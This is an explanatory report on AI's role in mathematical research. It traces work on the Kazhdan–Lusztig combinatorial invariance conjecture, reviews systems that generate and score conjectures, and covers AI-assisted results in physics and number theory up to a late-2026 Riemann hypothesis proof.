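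The mathematicians considered why extremal reflections might matter and found a way of splitting an interval in two, which they called a hypercube decomposition. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) describes it in full. The interval from 1324 to 3412 is an example.

1. Keep only the permutations with card 1 in first place. There are four: 1324, 1342, 1423 and 1432.
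2. Remove card 1 from each and renumber the rest. This gives 213, 231, 312 and 321, which is an interval for a pack of three cards.
3. Look at the arrows that leave this part. All of them swap card 1 with another card, so they are extremal reflections. Two start at the bottom, leading to 2314 and 3124, and they are two sides of a square whose fourth corner is 3214.

In larger intervals, the arrows leaving the smaller part span hypercubes of higher dimension. The earlier sum splits in the same way. The permutations with card 1 in first place contribute 2(q − 1) + (q − 1)² = q² − 1, and the other six contribute q³ − q. Blundell and colleagues proved a formula that splits the sum like this for every interval of permutations. One piece comes from the smaller pack, and the other from the hypercubes and the polynomials of shorter intervals.

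This is still not a proof of the conjecture, because finding the smaller part requires knowing where card 1 is. Someone with only the graph can look for parts to which hypercubes attach in the right way, but there may be several, and most may have nothing to do with card 1. The stronger conjecture of 2021 is that the formula gives the right polynomial for any such decomposition. If so, the original conjecture follows for permutations, since the recipe uses only the graph. The team checked the stronger conjecture on all of the roughly 3 million intervals with up to seven cards, and Blundell and colleagues report checking over a million more with eight or nine. That is decent evidence, though Pólya's statement held for about 900 million cases before one failed.

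Ernest Davis, who thought conventional statistics would have been enough for the knot theorem, considers the network's role much larger here. The input to the knot project was a short list of numbers that anyone could have plotted one by one. An interval with seven cards can contain 5,040 permutations, and it is not at all clear which numbers a statistician should extract from such a graph before running a regression. A network that works directly on graphs makes that choice unnecessary. But Davis says this use of a computer is not very different in kind from what experimental mathematicians had done for decades, and that it is uncertain whether the approach would help with many other problems.

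I agree with Davis about the larger role. The network gave the mathematicians a clue that went against their expectations, and the three knot inputs arguably did not. But the clue was only that certain arrows turned up too often. By this report's definition, the insight was the hypercube decomposition, which people came up with.

### What people built on it

Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz were among the first to use the decomposition, applying it to a related family of polynomials that count paths. Once all possible swaps are put in a suitable order, a path of arrows is increasing if the swaps along it come in that order. The number of increasing paths of each length does not depend on which suitable order is chosen, and these numbers determine the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. Barkley and Gaetz used hypercube decompositions to find a new proof of invariance for lower intervals, then extended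 it to a much wider class called elementary intervals.

That was progress on the old conjecture. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (Barkley and Gaetz, 2024) proved the stronger one for lower intervals, the first non-trivial class for which anyone had proved it. BBDVW are the initials of Blundell and the other 2021 collaborators. The polynomials of lower intervals were already known to depend only on the graph, but the paper showed that every hypercube decomposition of such an interval gives the correct polynomial.

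Other work modified the decomposition. Francesco Brenti and Mario Marietti introduced shortcuts, which roughly reduce counting increasing paths to counting shorter ones, by cutting the paths at well-chosen permutations. Esposito and Marietti (2024), in *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, repeated the cut to get a "double shortcut", defined a matching "amazing hypercube decomposition", and stated another conjecture that would imply invariance for permutations. Three years after the network's clue, several precise statements were known to imply the old conjecture, but none had been proved in general.

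Esposito and Marietti also developed a rival approach that does not use hypercubes. Every upward path of two arrows has a natural partner with the same ends and a different permutation in the middle. A flip replaces a two-arrow stretch of a path with its partner, and a flipclass is the set of all paths reachable from a given path by repeated flips. The interval from 1324 to 3412 has eight three-arrow paths from bottom to top. Flips connect them in a single ring, and exactly one of them is increasing. The flip conjecture is that any two flipclasses with the same structure contain the same number of increasing paths. It implies combinatorial invariance for Weyl groups, a large family of Coxeter groups that includes the permutations.

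The most general result came in January 2026, when Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026) proved in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* that the graph determines the coefficient of q, the number a in my examples, in every Coxeter group. The degree of the polynomial is always less than half the number of steps in the interval, so for intervals of up to four steps this coefficient is the only unknown. They also proved the full conjecture for intervals of up to six steps.

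In the summer of 2026, the conjecture had held in every case anyone had examined and had been proved for some large classes, but a general proof did not seem close. Progress was slow. For about twenty years, mathematicians had known how to compute the polynomial from the bare graph for lower intervals, which start at the unshuffled pack. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this for a larger family, which includes all intervals starting at most one step above the unshuffled pack. The algorithm uses special matchings, an older technique that pairs each permutation in an interval with one directly above or below it.

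### The proof of October 2026

*Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, the OpenAI manuscript dated September 24, 2026, proves the conjecture. The specialist Nicolás Libedinsky describes the result as covering it "in full generality", which means for all Coxeter groups and not only permutations.

The stronger conjecture of 2021 concerns only permutations, so even a complete proof of it would have left the question open for the other Coxeter groups. The flip conjecture could not have covered every Coxeter group either, because it is known to fail for type H, the family that contains the symmetries of the icosahedron. A proof for all Coxeter groups therefore needed something that was missing from both human approaches as they stood.

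Specialists reacted calmly and a little cautiously. Caselli and Marietti had finished a preliminary version of their paper before the release. They write that the conjecture was the main motivation for their algorithm, and that they consider their approach of independent interest "regardless of the eventual status of the claimed proof". In a November paper, *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) also write that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture. They cite the result without describing the method or mentioning a Lean certificate.

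PatternMiner, the system that Zeng and colleagues built, also worked on this conjecture as one of its five problems. For intervals of 13 steps, its language model produced a proposition that any counterexample would require two permutations of 12 cards for which undoing the same adjacent swap in both lowers the coefficient of q⁶ by more than 5. The model also stated a conjecture that would rule out such a pair. This was a sensible step that a graduate student might take, but proving the new conjecture would have settled the original one only for intervals of 13 steps, whereas the OpenAI model dealt with every length in every group.

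### Did the proof need the hypercubes?

It would be natural to judge the 2021 insight by whether the proof uses it, but either answer settles less than one might expect.

If the proof relies on hypercube decompositions, extended somehow beyond permutations, then an idea that people had because of a network's clue was a step towards a major theorem and clearly helped make the problem tractable. It would still be uncertain whether the theorem needed that idea, because a model trained on the research literature has presumably seen special matchings and flipclasses as well. To find out, someone would have to run the prover again using a model trained without the hypercube papers. A proof by another route would show that the idea was replaceable.

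If the proof does not use hypercubes at all, that would count against the 2021 hope that the decomposition was the key to the conjecture, and the effort to prove invariance through it would look like a detour. But the 2021 formula would still be true, and Barkley and Gaetz would still have used it to prove invariance for elementary intervals when nobody else could.

The stronger 2021 conjecture also has its own value, since invariance does not imply it. It proposes a way to calculate the polynomial directly from the graph, while invariance means only that the graph determines the polynomial. With the invariance theorem alone, one could in principle search the Coxeter groups for an interval with the same graph and calculate the polynomial there. This would give the right answer but would not explain how the graph determines the polynomial.

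Libedinsky (2026) makes the same distinction in *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities*. The paper describes two "dreams" that come from the conjecture. One is to define the polynomials directly from the structure of the interval, and the other is to classify which intervals have the same structure. Three sentences before citing the new proof, Libedinsky writes that both "remain wide open".

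In either case, this is a single conjecture, and the 2021 team chose to publish it because the method had produced something. It shows that a network's clue led to ideas that specialists found useful for years, but we can't tell from it how often that happens or how many equally good clues led nowhere.

### Who states and who proves

Libedinsky's paper is an example of how the work changed. Inspired by the combinatorial invariance conjecture, Libedinsky replaced the interval with a polytope, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions. He conjectured that, for a special family of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, polytopes of the same size and shape always give the same polynomial.

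Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tested the statement by computer. In one search it produced 212,441 polytopes with 113,620 different shapes, and 18,630 of the shapes came from more than one source. For one pair of polytopes with the same shape, the usual formula sums over 1,920 symmetries for one and 51,840 for the other, and the results agree. Given little more than the statement, Fable also wrote a three-page argument for it, similar to the approach Libedinsky had in mind. Libedinsky corrected errors in the argument, filled in details and rewrote it as a paper of more than twenty pages. The paper proves the statement and constructs the polynomial directly from the shape.

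In the flipclass paper, AI systems took over part of the stating as well. Esposito and colleagues drew the flips of a flipclass as a graph and looked at the rings that appear when one alternates between two kinds of flip. Their main theorem for Weyl groups is that a flipclass has exactly one increasing path if and only if none of its rings contains more than eight paths. If c(F) is the number of increasing paths in the flipclass F and c(S) the number for a ring S, half of the theorem comes from the upper bound

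c(F) ≤ 1 + Σ (c(S) − 1),

where the sum runs over all the rings. If every ring has c(S) = 1, the right-hand side is 1, so F has exactly one increasing path. The other half comes from a lower bound, which implies that no single ring can have a larger count than the whole flipclass.

The researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 work in parallel and coordinate with each other. According to the paper's disclosure, the models suggested the upper bound without a proof, but they also sketched a proof of a weaker result, which helped the researchers prove the upper bound. The models suggested both the statement and the proof of the lower bound.

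The short proof starts with a permutation x that some of the paths pass through after a given number of steps, and an order of the swaps in which those that lower x come first. Joining any increasing path that ends at x to any increasing path that starts there then gives another increasing path. The total number of increasing paths in the flipclass does not depend on the order, so it is at least the number found by joining paths at x. Repeating the argument handles several chosen permutations at once.

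Over the five years, people and machines have divided the work on this one subject in quite different ways:

| Result | Stated by | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercube formula (2021) | Mathematicians, after a network's clue | Mathematicians |
| Combinatorial invariance (October 2026) | Lusztig and Dyer, in the 1980s | OpenAI's model |
| Polytopal invariance (October 2026) | Libedinsky | Claude Fable 5, then Libedinsky with corrections |
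| Upper bound for flipclasses (November 2026) | AI models | Mathematicians, with help from an AI sketch |
| Lower bound for flipclasses (November 2026) | AI models | AI models |

Machines did both only in the last row, and that result is modest compared with the others. The models also worked with concepts from people, who had defined flipclasses and asked how many increasing paths they contain. Proposing the right inequality was still a real contribution, because half of the main theorem follows from it.

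Esposito and colleagues point out that Barkley, Gaetz, Brenti and Marietti had already used the same kind of argument, in the earlier papers on shortcuts, to show that certain hypercube decompositions give correct counts. They do not say whether the models got the idea from those papers. If so, the models brought a technique that people had developed for the 2021 decomposition into the 2026 approach, which was meant to do without that decomposition.

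## Can AI systems find conjectures worth proving?

When AI models suggested the flipclass bounds of November 2026, researchers had already decided what to count and why. Finding a conjecture worth proving without that help requires producing statements that are true and new, and recognising which of them justify the effort of a proof.

Truth and novelty need only a few lines of code. For every whole number n,

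(n + 17)² − (n + 5)² = 24n + 264.

A system meant to find good conjectures needs some way to score how interesting they are, because a statement can be new and true without being worth proving. For example, 17² − 5² = (17 − 5)(17 + 5) is true, and replacing 17 and 5 with other pairs of different whole numbers up to a million gives about 500 billion true statements. Nobody has written most of them down, but they are all cases of x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), which students learn at school, so proving another would teach a mathematician nothing. The Ramanujan Machine's formulas are far more interesting, but that program also looks for numerical matches and has no measure of which ones matter.

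### Early programs and their scores

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and built new ones from them. It relied on 243 hand-written rules of thumb, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). The rules scored the worth of each concept and possible task, and AM always worked on the highest-scoring task. One rule was to look at the extreme cases of any function that had scored well. For the function that counts a number's divisors, this leads to numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, though it could not prove anything.

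Lenat later doubted how much of this success was due to the rules. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown argued that AM had benefited from Lisp, the language it was written in. A short Lisp program for comparing two lists checks whether their first items are equal and then compares the rest in the same way. Deleting the check on the first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is how AM got its idea of number. Small random changes to short Lisp programs often produce something mathematically meaningful. As AM's definitions grew longer, this happened less often and AM stopped producing good ideas. In the same year, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether the published account of AM matched the program.

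Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston in the 1980s, has a better record. It proposed inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines, and tested them on a stored collection of graphs. Its best-known filter kept a new inequality only if it held for every stored graph and, for at least one of those graphs, gave a sharper bound than all the existing conjectures.

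For example, one of Graffiti's conjectures was that a connected graph's independence number (the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by a line) is at least the average distance between two points. For four points joined in a row, the independence number is 2 and the average distance is about 1.67. Suppose the program then tests a new candidate, that the independence number is at least the graph's radius, which is the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach all the others. The radius is 2, which is a better bound than 1.67, so the filter keeps the candidate.

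Fan Chung proved the conjecture about average distance in 1988, and others, including Paul Erdős, also worked on Graffiti's conjectures. Their interest is good evidence that some of the conjectures were worth the effort. The filter checked only whether a statement added information to a list, and people chose which graph properties went into the program.

HR, a program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, scored concepts with simple formulas. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it takes to build the concept. Productivity is the share of all concepts that HR built from the given concept. Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. From 1 to 100 there are 25 primes and 50 even numbers, so being prime has an applicability of 0.25 and being even has an applicability of 0.5. A property that every number has would score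 1, the maximum.

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared these formulas by using each to guide a program that had 60 seconds to build number theory from basic arithmetic. The program was scored on how many items it reached from a list of 180 taken from a textbook. It reached 4.4 on average when choosing at random, 5.7 when guided by applicability, and 8.6 when guided by comprehensibility, which was the best hand-written formula. The researchers then had a language model write scoring programs and repeatedly improve the most successful ones, much as AlphaEvolve does. With the best of these, the program reached about 24 items.

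That is a large improvement, but the list came from a textbook, so the scoring programs had learned to find what people already considered interesting. The programs also found definitions much more easily than conjectures. Even the best programs scored the concept of equality too highly because it is useful early on, and so produced too many redundant or empty statements.

### Language models and Lean filters

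More recent systems skip the hand-written rules and ask a language model for conjectures directly. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, start with a file from mathlib, Lean's shared library. OpenAI's o3 model reads the file and writes as many similar theorems as it can, without proofs. Software then applies three filters:

1. Lean must be able to parse the statement.
2. Lean's `exact?` command, which looks for an existing theorem that immediately gives the result, must find nothing.
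3. `aesop`, a command that tries to find simple proofs automatically, must fail.

New statements that pass the first two filters go back into the prompt for the next round, up to 15 rounds. The model wrote 12,289 statements from 40 files. Lean could parse 10,950 of them, 4,130 counted as new, and 3,776 of those also counted as non-trivial.

These 3,776 statements may be false. In one batch of 192 topology conjectures, some true and some false, an AI prover proved only 47 with 128 attempts at each. The researchers wanted training problems for provers, so importance mattered little, and they report no ratings by mathematicians. The theorems they list as proved include that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open (a set is semi-open if it lies within the closure of its interior) and that the empty set is semi-open, which is obvious from the definition.

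The filters are also weaker than their names suggest. My identity with 17 and 5 would probably pass all three if written for integers. The library is unlikely to contain it, and `aesop` is not designed for this sort of algebra, though another Lean command, `ring`, would prove it at once. A theorem from a 1960s paper that nobody has added to mathlib would also count as new. Das similarly points out that Lean depends on libraries built largely by hand, so people often still have to assess novelty. The system by Wong, Zeng and colleagues, discussed below, relies on the same commands. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an attempt to build a complete system for checking novelty with Lean and concludes that it does not solve the problem.

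A second system from many of the same researchers comes closer to finding something that mattered. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a language model writes conjectures and another makes up to 16 attempts to prove each one. Every proved theorem goes into a library that both copies can read.

The separation matters because a model that writes a theorem and its proof together mostly produces easy theorems. Let s be the chance that the model states a particular theorem and r the chance that one attempt at a proof succeeds. If it does both at once, the theorem appears at a rate proportional to s · r. With N attempts per statement, the rate is proportional to

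s · (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ).

If the model is equally likely to state an easy theorem with r = 0.9 and a hard one with r = 0.05, the easy theorem appears 18 times as often when each gets one attempt, but less than twice as often when each gets 16.

The researchers tested the model on three little-known kinds of set from topology, renamed P1, P2 and P3 so that it could not recall known results about them. They wanted to see whether it would find that the intersection of two P2 sets is also P2. This is the hardest step in showing that the P2 sets form a topology of their own, which is what makes the concept useful. The system found the theorem in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop that wrote statements and proofs together produced 328 theorems per run, compared with the system's 106, but never found this one.

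This is good evidence that a language model can state a worthwhile theorem when someone gives it the right definitions. But each run produced about a hundred theorems, and the system could not pick out this one. The researchers recognised it because they had chosen it in advance from a published paper.

### Constructions first, proofs afterwards

AlphaEvolve avoids having to judge which questions are interesting by starting from ones people already care about. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem needed a scoring function, such as the number of points in a set that avoids some forbidden pattern. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for most problems and improved on it for several.

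Sometimes the winning program contains a formula that seems to work for every size, although AlphaEvolve has tested only a few. The claim that it always works is then an ordinary mathematical conjecture. The team could pass it to Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, for a proof in mathematical prose, and to AlphaProof for a proof in Lean. In principle, this automates every step between the scoring function and the Lean proof, but *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes people reviewing AlphaEvolve's outputs, verifying the numbers and reconstructing missing arguments.

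These systems filter candidates by score, so the people who chose the problem effectively judge quality. If mathematicians have tried for decades to make some number larger, a construction that makes it larger is interesting by definition. This works well until the search finds something interesting that the score does not reward. In the hypercube search, for example, AlphaEvolve discarded early versions of the digit-reversal rule. Ju and Dong see this as a limit of the approach itself, because such systems find specific objects and do not try to formulate concepts that connect different areas.

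A conjecture is also worth proving if another result depends on it. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that worked on a problem about materials with a fine repeating structure. The problem was to find how quickly the exact behaviour of such a material approaches a simpler averaged description as the size ε of the repeating cells shrinks. While exploring, the system stated that solutions of the equation for a single cell are suitably smooth, but it could not prove this. The researchers later realised that their main proof depended on it. They suggested a few general tools, without saying how to use them, and the system then found a proof. This allowed the researchers to show that the error in the averaged description is at most a constant times √ε.

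The system's conjecture was clearly worth proving, but the system did not identify it as such. The credit for stating it is also slightly unclear because, according to another passage in the paper, a human expert conjectured that the property should hold after noticing that the system had used it without justification.

### A search for the next Riemann hypothesis

In July 2026, Wong and colleagues aimed much higher in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, seeking problems whose proofs could reorganise an area of research. GPT Pro first proposes conjectures in areas where there is already some evidence of a pattern. The same model then scores each one out of 10 for how fundamental, new and potentially significant it is. Finally, each conjecture goes through the three Lean filters described above.

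All 20 candidates passed all three filters, but their Lean versions contain hardly any mathematics. The one for the highest-scoring candidate, about random constraint problems, amounts to the claim that if any object X is in the class labelled C013, has the proxy object labelled C013 and has four numbered invariants, then X satisfies the relation labelled C013. The statements in the paper name these things but don't define them. Lean can parse such a statement just as an English speaker can parse "every glorp with a flim is a brax". No library theorem could settle it and no automatic command could prove it, so it was almost guaranteed to pass the novelty and triviality filters.

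The filters tested so little that they passed C012, which the paper says "is not a single conjecture" but a list of possible directions. The critic did better, giving it 2 out of 10 on every scale, compared with 8.5 for the top candidate. It also gave low scores to a supposed correspondence between quantum entanglement and the primes. So the model could at least tell vague proposals from more specific ones. But the same model wrote and scored the candidates, and the paper reports no ratings by mathematicians. For most of the candidates, it is hard even to say what a proof would have to show until someone writes out the definitions.

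### A formula for gluons

A physics case from February 2026 is much more convincing. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and a scattering amplitude is a number physicists use to calculate how likely one set of particles is to turn into another. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on how its spin is oriented. According to a standard argument, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has negative helicity, at least in the simplest approximation, which ignores diagrams with loops.

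*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that this argument has a gap. The argument assumes that the momenta are not specially aligned, but for one kind of alignment the amplitude can be nonzero. That alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so it does not occur in ordinary collisions.

The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for three to six gluons. The expressions quickly got out of control, and the one for six gluons has 32 terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro reduced them to much simpler forms in a special case where one gluon comes in and all the others go out. For four gluons, the result is

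¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁),

where each sg is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the gluons in its label. The simplified expression for three gluons has one bracket, and the ones for five and six have three and four. From these cases, the model guessed a formula for any number n of gluons:

A = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻²) · ∏ (sg₍ₘ,ₘ₊₁₎ + sg₍₁,₂…ₘ₎), for m from 2 to n − 1.

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the brackets together, and the second sign in each bracket compares gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. The two signs in a bracket add up to 2, 0 or −2, so each bracket contributes 1, 0 or −1 after division by 2. The amplitude is therefore 1, 0 or −1, and it is 0 if any bracket has opposite signs.

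An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from a known recursion that builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones. In the special case, an argument about weighted averages shows that all but one of the terms in the recursion contain a factor of zero. Rewriting the remaining term with signs gives the formula. The physicists checked the result by hand and confirmed that it satisfies several conditions any such amplitude must meet.

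Compared with the knot theorem, the machines took over the middle of the process:

| | Knot theorem (2021) | Gluon formula (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | Mathematicians | Physicists |
| Produced the examples | Software, for about 2.7 million knots | Physicists, by hand, for three to six gluons |
| Found the pattern | A network narrowed the inputs to three, and mathematicians defined the slope | GPT-5.2 Pro |
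| Stated the conjecture | Mathematicians, wrongly at first | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Proved it | Mathematicians | An internal OpenAI model |

GPT-5.2 Pro produced an exact formula from four examples, while the knot network needed millions to give people a hint. GPT-5.2 Pro could do this because its examples were algebraic expressions, which carry much more information than columns of numbers, and because it could rewrite them. Some caution about credit is reasonable, since two of the five authors work at OpenAI, but both accounts are consistent about who conjectured the formula and who proved it.

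Physicists already wanted a short formula, so the model did not have to judge whether one was worth finding. They have valued short formulas for gluon amplitudes since the 1980s, when Parke and Taylor found a one-term expression for the case with two negative gluons. After printing the 32-term expression, Guevara and colleagues remark that they clearly need a more concise one. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years, told OpenAI that finding a simple formula had always seemed to him "fiddly" and possibly something computers could automate. He said such formulas matter because they often lead physicists to deeper structures.

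The team reports that GPT-5.2 has already helped extend the result to gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites the result as confirming an earlier conjecture about where these amplitudes can be nonzero. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) calls it genuinely new but asks how far the method generalises. The method should work best where people can calculate a few small cases exactly and have reason to expect a simple answer.

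### Do models and people find the same things interesting?

If models are to choose questions themselves, it matters whether they judge interest as people do. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) compared the two on a set of 18 competition problems. In the study, 63 people with some college mathematics, recruited online, and 12 language models rated how interesting the problems were on a scale from 0 to 100.

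The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. So the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. But the sample had only 18 problems, and two were controls, including "What is 28 + 13?". Models and people can easily agree that this one is dull, and that probably raises the correlation.

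The study also found that reasoning models barely distinguished how interesting a problem was from how difficult it was, whereas people treated the two as fairly different. In people's ratings, one accounted for 47% of the variation in the other on average, compared with 90% or more in the reasoning models' ratings. This would be a serious flaw in a system that chose research problems, because it is easy to write down very hard problems that are pointless. The researchers also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting, for example whether an elegant statement matters. The competitors' answers varied widely, while most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

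The most relevant test used problems that models had written. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, a new group of 30 people rated the rest, and the average ratings for the three models' problems were between 59 and 63 out of 100. People evidently found many of the problems reasonably interesting, but the models were poor at predicting which ones. The best correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.34, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation and could easily be due to chance. Models that agreed well with people on human-written problems did not do noticeably better here.

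A system that invents its own questions would have to judge this kind of problem. But none of the raters were research mathematicians, whose idea of a good conjecture probably has little to do with what makes a good competition problem. The study shows that agreement on familiar problems is weak evidence of taste. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, so it can't establish how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

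### Can taste be learned?

One reason to expect taste to remain human is that how interesting a statement is, unlike whether it is true, depends on what people want. Factoring large numbers mattered much more to the world after 1977, when the RSA system made the security of messages depend on how hard factoring is, even though the mathematics of factoring had not changed. Studying the mathematics alone therefore cannot reveal how interesting a problem is.

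This argument seems right about where the standard comes from, but it does not follow that only people can apply it. A good research supervisor can often tell which problems a student will enjoy without sharing the student's tastes, and a model might similarly learn to predict what mathematicians will value.

Mathematicians leave plenty of evidence about which results they value, such as the papers they cite and the lemmas and definitions they reuse for decades. A good lemma also shortens other proofs by a measurable amount. A lemma that takes 30 pages to prove but saves 5 pages in each of 10 later proofs saves 20 pages overall. The smoothness property that Liu and colleagues needed was valuable in this way because a larger proof depended on it.

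Each of these measures would go wrong if a system tried to maximise it. Citations arrive late and partly follow fashion, so a model trained on them might learn to write variations on popular topics. Reuse favours basic concepts that appear everywhere. Proof length would have to be measured on a fixed list of theorems, since a program could otherwise invent a useless lemma and a hundred useless theorems that follow from it. People would have to supply that list, or at least the rules for making it, so the measure would still depend on their purposes.

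I find the reply to the argument from purposes mostly convincing for established fields, which have a long record of what turned out to be useful. It is weaker for a new concept that nobody has cited or reused yet, because a measure based on past use would score it zero even if it will be very important in twenty years.

### The mathematical mine

In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (October 2026), the mathematician Vincent Runge describes research in a way that gives new concepts a special role. He compares mathematics to a mine in which results are diamonds and proofs are the tunnels that lead to them. The miner is an AI system with maps (the existing literature), tools such as Lean, a brain (a language model) and limited computing power.

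A machine left to explore gradually fills in the territory it can reach from what is already known. Runge calls this convexification, after the geometric operation of adding all the points that lie between the points of a set. The unit distance proof fits this picture well because it connected two areas that mathematicians already knew. Runge hypothesizes that some work will still lie outside this territory, such as unexpected definitions, new viewpoints and research the machine would not have found alone. Once people add this work to what is known, the reachable territory grows and the machine starts filling it in again.

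The boundary of the machine's territory is hard to locate. Runge also expects new definitions to emerge inside it, so only the unexpected ones count as outside, and the boundary depends on what "unexpected" means. If the outside means whatever the machine would not have found, then by definition the machine will not find it. The substantive claim is that there will always be something valuable outside and that people will be able to reach it. Runge presents this as a hypothesis and offers no experiment to support it.

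The proposal does include a more precise notion, the machine's horizon. For a machine M with computing budget B, it is the set of statements T that the machine can prove with at least some chosen probability p:

H(B; p) = {T : P(M proves T within budget B) ≥ p}.

With p = 0.5, for example, the horizon contains every theorem that the machine would prove at least half the time. This definition measures the ability to prove a given statement, but not the ability to think of it. The horizon also depends on the budget. In principle, a program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually reach any provable statement, so the machine could prove the theorems beyond its horizon with a large enough budget.

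The most useful part of the idea may be Runge's suggestion to value a contribution by how much computing it saves once a machine has absorbed it. Suppose a machine needs 50 hours to prove each of 100 theorems, but only 10 hours each after absorbing a paper with a new definition. The paper has saved 4,000 hours, even if it proves nothing difficult itself. This measure would reward a good viewpoint long before citations could, though only if the 100 theorems were worth proving. One could also apply it to definitions that machines propose. If some of these regularly saved as much computing as the best human ones, there would be little reason to think that machines cannot find new viewpoints.

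## Is explanation now the bottleneck?

Runge's measure counts only what a machine gains from a new proof or definition. People usually also want to know why a result holds, which has lately become harder to find out. In 2021 the knot theorists had found a pattern and still needed a proof. By late 2026 mathematicians often have a computer-checked proof that nobody can explain. Machines have made proof so much faster that explanation may now be the bottleneck.

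### What a correct proof can lack

For every whole number n, n³ − n is a multiple of 6. One complete proof, which Lean would accept, is a list of cases. Only the remainder when n is divided by 6 matters, so it is enough to check n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6.

But checking the six cases doesn't show why the result holds. A better proof factors n³ − n into (n − 1) · n · (n + 1), the product of three whole numbers in a row. One of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is a multiple of 6. The same idea shows that the product of four whole numbers in a row is always a multiple of 24, and the product of five is always a multiple of 120, which the six cases don't suggest. A person who remembered only "three numbers in a row" could rebuild the better proof years later.

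A correct proof can therefore lack a reason, a reusable idea or a summary that a person can hold in mind, and it can have one of these without the others. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) mentions the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The 1976 proof has a short summary. Every map contains at least one arrangement from a certain list, and a counterexample containing any of them could be turned into a smaller counterexample. But a computer had to check well over a thousand arrangements, and those checks give no real reason why four colours are enough.

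Moradifam's other precedent is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to more than ten thousand pages. No one is expected to hold all of it in mind, but each part had a human author who could explain it.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20 as a four-page announcement and a Lean archive of about 17 million lines. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions.

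They started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated 10 times, there are at most 100 solutions. Such repeats are hard to get with ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge compares getting them to differentiating whole numbers.

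Alpöge had combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and steered the work towards a similar situation in number theory. That led to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain corresponds to one repeat. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum over primes up to a trillion would take about a million lifts. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

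This was human-in-the-loop discovery. Alpöge chose the problem and found the analogy, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge also admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics, so even the proof's human author cannot yet explain all of it.

The truth of the theorem is not in doubt. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the code proves the intended statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

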